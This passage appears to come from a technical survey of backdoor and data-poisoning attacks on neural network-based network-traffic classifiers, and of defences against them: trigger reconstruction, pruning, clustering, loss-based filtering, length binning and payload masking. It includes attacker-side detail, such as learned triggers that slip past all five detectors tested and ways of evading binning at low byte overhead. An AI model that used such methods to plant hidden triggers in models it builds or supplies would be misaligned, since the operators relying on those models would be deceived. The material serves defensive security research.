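TrapFlow's overhead is 73.7%, about 3,700 times the 0.02% of *TrojanFlow*. Tor's fixed cell size explains little of this gap, because the smallest possible trigger on Tor, one extra cell, would also add only 0.02% to a page load of 5,000 cells.

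The difference in access is a better explanation. The attacker in *TrojanFlow* controls training and can teach the network to respond strongly to a single extra byte, which makes $J$ large in the equation for $\phi$. A website can influence $J$ only through the traffic it sends, and it does not know which classifier the observer uses, so it has to make $\delta$ large instead.

A website may not need the full 20,000 packets. The heavy version uses five times as much dummy data as the light version but lowers RF's accuracy by only 11 percentage points more, from 16.8% to 5.8%.

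## Detecting and removing traffic backdoors

An operator can look for a backdoor in the trained model, in its training data or in incoming traffic. Operators who download a model usually don't get its training data. Those who train a classifier on their own traffic recordings can inspect them, but may not know what to look for.

### Searching a model for a trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), proposed a way to reconstruct a trigger without any examples of it. To make a clean model label every kind of traffic as Netflix, someone would have to change most of each flow. In a backdoored model whose target class is Netflix, a small trigger is enough. For each class in turn, Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the smallest change that moves inputs from all the other classes into it. It applies a mask $w$ and a pattern $p$ to each input $x$:

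$$x' = (1-w)\odot x + w\odot p$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. Where the mask is 0, the input keeps its value, and where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces it. For a candidate target class $y$, the search minimises

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f(x'),\, y\big) + \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The first term is low when the model puts the altered inputs in class $y$. The second sums the mask's values, which favours small changes.

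The search produces one mask size for each class. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes how the method then looks for an outlier. If $n_{\min}$ is the smallest mask size, $\tilde n$ is the median size and MAD is the median distance of the sizes from $\tilde n$, the anomaly index is

$$A = \frac{|n_{\min} - \tilde n|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

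An index above 2 marks the class as a likely target. Suppose nine of ten applications need masks of size 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61, 62, 63 and 65, while the tenth needs only 12. The median is 59.5, the MAD is 2.5 and the index is 12.8, so the tenth application is almost certainly the target class.

This test cannot work on a classifier with only two classes, such as malicious and harmless. Two mask sizes are always equally far from their median, so the index is $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, however small the trigger is. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) also rules out Neural Cleanse for such classifiers because it needs more detailed labels.

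Sample-specific triggers may evade Neural Cleanse, which uses the same mask and pattern for every input. It can find a fixed trigger, such as a run of full packets at the end of a flow. But the learned trigger of *TrojanFlow* adds bytes in different places in each flow, so there may be no single pattern that works on all of them. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) had already used triggers that worked only on the images they were made for, and its backdoored models got past Neural Cleanse.

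Ning and colleagues tested five detectors, including Neural Cleanse. TABOR refines the same kind of search, and GangSweep, which they had helped develop, generates candidate triggers with a neural network. Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) raises the output of individual neurons and checks whether one class then dominates the predictions. Universal Litmus Patterns are learned test inputs meant to reveal a backdoor through the model's outputs. All five detectors missed the learned trigger in both packet lengths and payload bytes. All five detected 1D-BadNet, the run of full packets, and all except ABS detected 1D-SIG, the wave.

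The published results only show whether the detectors caught each attack. They don't include tests on clean models, so the false alarm rate is unknown. It is also unclear which network was backdoored with the fixed patterns. If it was one that reads packet lengths, the detectors found a 1D-BadNet backdoor that worked only 12% of the time. That would be surprising, because these methods look for a pattern that nearly always works.

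Apart from the variation between flows, Neural Cleanse may have failed because it blends a fixed pattern into the input, whereas *TrojanFlow* adds to the existing packet lengths. Even a fixed rule, such as one extra byte in every seventh packet, is hard to express as a pattern of lengths, because each new length depends on the old one. A radio experiment also suggests that the form of the trigger matters. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026), the trigger was a distortion from the transmitter's amplifier, which no added pattern can imitate. Neural Cleanse gave every class an index between 0.92 and 1.13 and flagged none.

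Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods of finding triggers assume a static pattern in the input. Their method searches the model's internal features instead. It might work on *TrojanFlow*, because its triggered flows formed a separate cluster in the plot of those features, but Ning and colleagues did not test this kind of method.

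### A search adapted to flow statistics

Spelter and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse did not transfer directly to intrusion detection, where the inputs are statistics with different scales and meanings. Their search changes one statistic at a time by adding a fixed amount, replacing the value, or copying a value from harmless traffic. It records the smallest change that makes the classifier label most malicious flows as harmless.

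This search was not enough by itself, because clean models are also very sensitive to some statistics. When the trigger was in the rate of packets sent back by the server, that statistic came only 21st in the ranking. The researchers therefore trained a second model of the same design on a small set of trusted data and ran the search on both. For statistic $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the two models in the smallest successful change, and $a_i$ the difference in the highest success rate, each divided by its largest value across all statistics. The score is

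$$S_i = \frac{d_i + a_i + \sqrt{d_i^2 + a_i^2}}{3}$$

With this comparison, the packet rate ranked first, scoring 0.99. A trigger in the flow's duration also ranked first, at 1.07, with the runner-up at 0.67. A trigger in the total time between the server's packets scored 0.89, second to an untouched statistic at 0.91.

An analyst can use the score to choose which statistics to inspect, but a high score doesn't establish that a backdoor exists. Because of the division, some statistic always has $d_i = 1$ unless the two models agree perfectly. The top score is therefore at least $(1+0+1)/3$, or 0.67, even when both models are clean and differ only by chance.

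### Repairing the model

An operator can also try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. Ning and colleagues tested three methods on the payload-based classifier. For fine-tuning, they trained the classifier for 20 more rounds on 10% of the clean training data. In what they call patching, the operator collects triggered samples, labels them correctly and trains the classifier on them. Pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean data, on the assumption that neurons that detect the trigger stay inactive without it.

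The table gives the fall in attack success rate in percentage points. Each rate in brackets is the original success rate minus that fall.

| Repair | Learned trigger | 1D-SIG | 1D-BadNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.0 (94.8%) | 58.6 (20.1%) | 66.9 (15.7%) |
| Patching | 34.6 (65.2%) | 76.2 (2.5%) | 81.3 (1.3%) |
| Pruning 60% of neurons | 8.3 (91.5%) | 70.0 (8.7%) | 72.2 (10.4%) |
| Pruning 85% of neurons | 42.0 (57.8%) | 75.1 (3.6%) | 76.6 (6.0%) |

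Patching made the fixed patterns almost completely ineffective, but the learned trigger still worked about two thirds of the time. Pruning 60% of the neurons lowered clean accuracy by 5 to 6 points. Pruning 85% lowered it by about 37 points, which would make the classifier useless, and even then the learned trigger worked more than half the time.

*TrojanFlow* gives explanations for these results that are hard to reconcile. It attributes the backdoor's survival under fine-tuning to triggered and clean samples being well separated inside the network, and its survival under pruning to their features being "highly entangled" and using the same neurons. Both could be true if the two kinds of sample activate the same neurons in different combinations, but the paper does not check this.

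Patching probably failed because a limited set of triggered samples covers only some of the triggers the generator can produce. The paper does not give the number of samples. If the attacker's malware carries the generator, an operator who finds the generator on an infected computer could use it to produce any number of correctly labelled examples. That might make patching much more effective, though nobody has reported trying it.

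Repairs also tend to work better with more clean data. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues tested Selective Amnesia, which trains a model on random labels until it loses both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with clean data. On a neural network that detects the Neris botnet, clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and with 10% it fell further but not to zero. In *BadTime* (2025), which attacks models that forecast time series, fine-tuning removed 18% to 52% of the backdoor with the least clean data and 86% to 95% with the most. Accuracy on clean data stayed nearly the same throughout, so the victim could not use it to check whether the repair had worked.

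The repairs tested against *TrojanFlow* may also have been fairly weak. For image classifiers, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) found that some newer kinds of fine-tuning worked better than plain fine-tuning, but that none of the newer pruning methods did better than Fine-Pruning, the 2018 method that Ning and colleagues used.

Pruning worked much better for Spelter and colleagues, who had a fixed trigger and knew which statistic it was in. They compared the neural network's activity with and without the trigger, removed the neurons that responded most to it, and fine-tuned the rest on clean data.

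| Training data poisoned | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

Spelter and colleagues note that the exception occurred at 0.005%, the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack always succeeded. They do not explain why this rate would make the backdoor harder to remove, and they mention no repeated runs, so the exception may be due to chance. Pruning is unreliable on other tabular data, even for fixed triggers. *CatBack* (2025) reports that the backdoor often survived pruning of up to 90% of neurons followed by fine-tuning.

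### Clustering a model's responses

Defences that work on training data look for poisoned samples so that the operator can remove them and retrain. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses the trained model to find them. A network may assign one sample to a class because of its ordinary features and another because of a trigger. The method takes the outputs of the last hidden layer for all samples in a class and divides them into two clusters. If the clusters are clearly distinct, the smaller one probably contains the poisoned samples.

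Chathoth and Lee tried this on their burst trigger, using a model that distinguishes harmless traffic from three types of attack. They took harmless samples and triggered malicious samples that the model had accepted as harmless, and clustered them together. The triggered samples ended up in both clusters. The researchers also calculated silhouette scores, which compare a sample's average distance $a$ to its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

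$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score near 1 means well-separated clusters. The average score was 0.62 for two clusters, 0.73 for three and 0.72 for four. Chathoth and Lee conclude that the method failed.

The mixing of samples supports that conclusion better than the scores do. Harmless traffic from nine different devices could easily form several clusters, with the triggered samples in a separate one. Chathoth and Lee do not report what the three clusters contained. The test also used triggered attacks, whereas the poisoned samples in the training set were harmless traffic with a burst added, so it does not measure how well the method would clean the training data.

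Høyheim and colleagues cluster something more informative, namely how much each feature contributed to the result. In a network whose neurons output either zero or an unchanged positive sum, the score for a single input $x_i$ is a weighted sum of its features. The contribution of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\, x_{ij}$$

where $\beta_{ij}$ is the weight that applies to that input. Triggered samples should have similar contributions from the trigger feature, so they form a cluster, and comparing this cluster with the largest one identifies the feature.

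They tested the method on simulated attacks against a small company, with 121 features per flow. The trigger was a maximum time-to-live (TTL) of 66, in data where the usual values were 62 to 64. One cluster contained 3,233 flows, all with the value 66, and only three flows with that value were outside it. When the trigger also set the minimum TTL to 61, the method missed 430 of 3,573 triggered flows, or 12%.

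The researchers removed the backdoor without retraining by setting to zero the weights that carried the trigger feature into the network for this cluster. The model's accuracy rose from 5% to 91% on malicious flows with the first trigger and from 0% to 90% on those with the second, with almost no loss on clean traffic.

These triggers were easy to detect and remove, however. Counting TTL values would have shown that 66 was unusual, and the model could work without TTL because it is normally a weak sign of whether traffic is malicious. Packet lengths, by contrast, are the main information a flow-based classifier uses, and a trigger spread over 256 of them would affect each one much less. The method also needs data that contain the trigger, and an analyst has to decide whether a suspicious feature is a backdoor or a quirk of the data.

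### Looking for unusual training samples

A simpler approach is to look for outliers without using the classifier. Severi and colleagues tested their clean-label attack, published in 2023, against Isolation Forest. This algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random values, and unusual samples tend to end up alone after only a few splits. They trained it on a clean tenth of the training data and used it to look for poisoned samples at a poisoning rate of 1%.

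Isolation Forest's area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all possible thresholds, was between 0.045 and 0.099. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, a random ranking has a precision of about 0.01 at every threshold and therefore an area of about 0.01, so Isolation Forest did about 4.5 to 10 times better than chance. An analyst who worked through its ranked list would still find mostly harmless samples.

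The detector's yes-or-no decisions were worse than its ranking. Their F1 was between 0.012 and 0.019. Flagging every sample would find all the poison with a precision of 0.01, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.01 \times 1}{0.01 + 1} \approx 0.020$$

so the chosen threshold threw away whatever the ranking had to offer.

Severi and colleagues also compared the whole poisoned training set with the clean one, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. For all three versions of the trigger, the distance was well below the 0.24 between the ordinary training and test data. This is weak evidence that the trigger is inconspicuous, because comparing whole datasets can hardly detect a small amount of poison, however strange it is. If the added connections made up 1% of the log and had nothing in common with normal traffic, the distance would still be only 0.07. At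 10% of the log, it would be 0.23.

### Filtering clusters by loss

Severi and colleagues proposed a better defence in 2024, based on how their own attack works. An effective trigger must use features that matter to the classifier, so a defender can ignore the others. The method ranks the features with a decision tree and keeps only the top four of about 1,100. It then groups the samples labelled harmless into clusters, often hundreds. Poisoned samples have similar values in these features and tend to fall into a few small clusters.

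To find those clusters, the defender trains a model on the largest cluster and all the malicious samples, which should both be free of poison. The defender then computes the model's loss, or prediction error, on each remaining cluster. Poisoned samples resemble malicious traffic but have the label "harmless", so their loss is high. The defender adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training data, retrains, and repeats until the training data includes 80% of the clusters. The defender treats the rest as suspicious and can either discard them (filtering) or replace their most important features with values from the accepted data (patching, though *TrojanFlow* uses that term differently).

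The results below are for gradient-boosted trees that detect the Neris botnet.

| Training data poisoned | Success rate, no defence | Success rate, filtering | F1, filtering | Success rate, patching | F1, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 85.9% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 94.8% | 11.0% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 95.4% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 9.3% | 92.6% |
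| 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 95.3% |

This is the strongest published result against a trigger made of real connections, and the method needs neither trusted clean data nor a particular type of model. In the 2023 experiments, the same kind of classifier had an F1 of 95.9% without poison or defence. Filtering lowered this to about 86% in one case and left it unchanged in others. False alarms ranged from 0.02% to 0.21% of harmless samples. Patching stopped slightly fewer attacks than filtering, but F1 varied less.

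More poisoned samples got past the defense when the attacker used a statistical model to make the trigger blend in, but this also made the attack less effective. The blended trigger often made the neural network assign the wrong label even when no training data had been poisoned. Cleaning the training data cannot prevent these errors, and they mean that part of the trigger's success rate of more than 70% in the 2023 experiments did not come from a backdoor.

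An attacker who knows about the defence could put part of the trigger in unimportant features, so that the poisoned samples no longer cluster. Severi and colleagues expect this to weaken the attack as well, but they did not test it.

For images, Anti-Backdoor Learning uses loss in the opposite way. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), it treats samples whose loss is low early in training as suspicious, because a network learns a simple trigger faster than the real task. The two methods are compatible because poisoned samples have a high loss on a model that wasn't trained on them and a low loss on a model that has just learned them. Early loss may be less useful for traffic if the ordinary classes are also easy to learn.

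Some defences guarantee mathematically that a limited number of poisoned samples cannot change a prediction. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. A poisoned sample can affect only one vote, so if the winning class leads by 20 votes, nine poisoned samples cannot change the result. Severi and colleagues note that with 250 models on a standard image dataset, the method could guarantee only half of the predictions against nine added or removed samples. Poisoning 0.1% of a million traffic samples would mean 1,000 poisoned samples, far more than such a guarantee covers.

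### Rounding packet lengths

An operator can also remove detail from the traffic before it reaches the classifier. A one-byte trigger depends on exact packet lengths, so giving the classifier less precise lengths should weaken it. The figures that follow are calculations, not test results.

Suppose the operator replaces each packet length $L$ with the number of a 128-byte bin:

$$b = \left\lfloor \frac{L}{128} \right\rfloor$$

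Packet lengths from 512 to 639 bytes all fall in bin 4. Adding a byte to a 600-byte packet therefore leaves its bin unchanged, but adding one to a 639-byte packet moves it to bin 5. If lengths are spread evenly, one added byte changes the bin of one packet in 128.

The learned trigger of *TrojanFlow* adds about 36 bytes to a flow of 256 packets with a mean length of 700 bytes, one byte each to 36 packets. The expected number of changed bins is 36/128, or 0.28, and the chance that none changes is

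$$\left(\frac{127}{128}\right)^{36} \approx 0.75$$

Three quarters of triggered flows would therefore look exactly like clean ones. But real lengths are not spread evenly, so the trigger would get through more often if a common size falls just below a boundary, and less often if none does.

Binning loses information because it reduces about 1,500 possible lengths to 12 bins. A bare acknowledgement and a 120-byte chat message would both be in bin 0, and applications that differ only by a few bytes per message would become harder to distinguish. The loss of accuracy would depend on the task, so an operator would have to measure it. The operator would also have to train a new classifier on the bins, because one trained on exact lengths may behave unpredictably with rounded ones. An attacker who supplies the classifier can train the backdoor on binned lengths.

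An attacker who knows the boundaries can choose packets that are already close to one. With evenly spread lengths, 256 packets include about two that need one byte to cross, two that need two bytes, and so on. Moving 36 packets would take

$$2 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 18) = 342 \text{ bytes}$$

or an overhead of 0.19%, roughly ten times that of the original trigger but still tiny. The operator could hide the boundaries by adding a secret number to every length before binning. The attacker would then have to add 128 bytes to a packet to be sure of moving it up by one bin, and 36 packets would take 4,608 bytes, an overhead of 2.6%. That is still far below the 9.2% of 1D-BadNet. The new bins would also be common in clean traffic, so the attacker might need a larger or more regular pattern for the classifier to learn.

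Rounding packet lengths does little against triggers that do not depend on exact lengths. A burst of 150-byte packets would still raise the flow's packet count, and extra connections would still raise the totals. TLS also allows the sender to add padding, which obscures lengths in a similar way, but an operator cannot rely on it when the attacker controls the sending program.

### Masking payload bytes

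The operator of a payload-based classifier can replace all encrypted bytes with a constant, both in training and in use. This removes any trigger written into the ciphertext, whether fixed or sample-specific, even if the operator does not know what it looks like. The replacement should reduce accuracy only slightly on modern encrypted traffic, judging by the payload tests of Wickramasinghe and colleagues.

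The operator should leave the readable handshake visible, since it held most of the useful payload information in the tests by Liu and colleagues. But a trigger in the Client Hello would then still reach the classifier, as would one in a header field such as the TCP window size. The operator can mask header fields that reveal little about the application, though the classifier will lose some accuracy if it has been using them.

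Masking also leaves the payload length visible if zeros still follow the constant bytes in a short packet. Filling the rest of the input with the same constant would hide the length but would probably reduce the accuracy of a model like YaTC, which infers lengths from the bytes.
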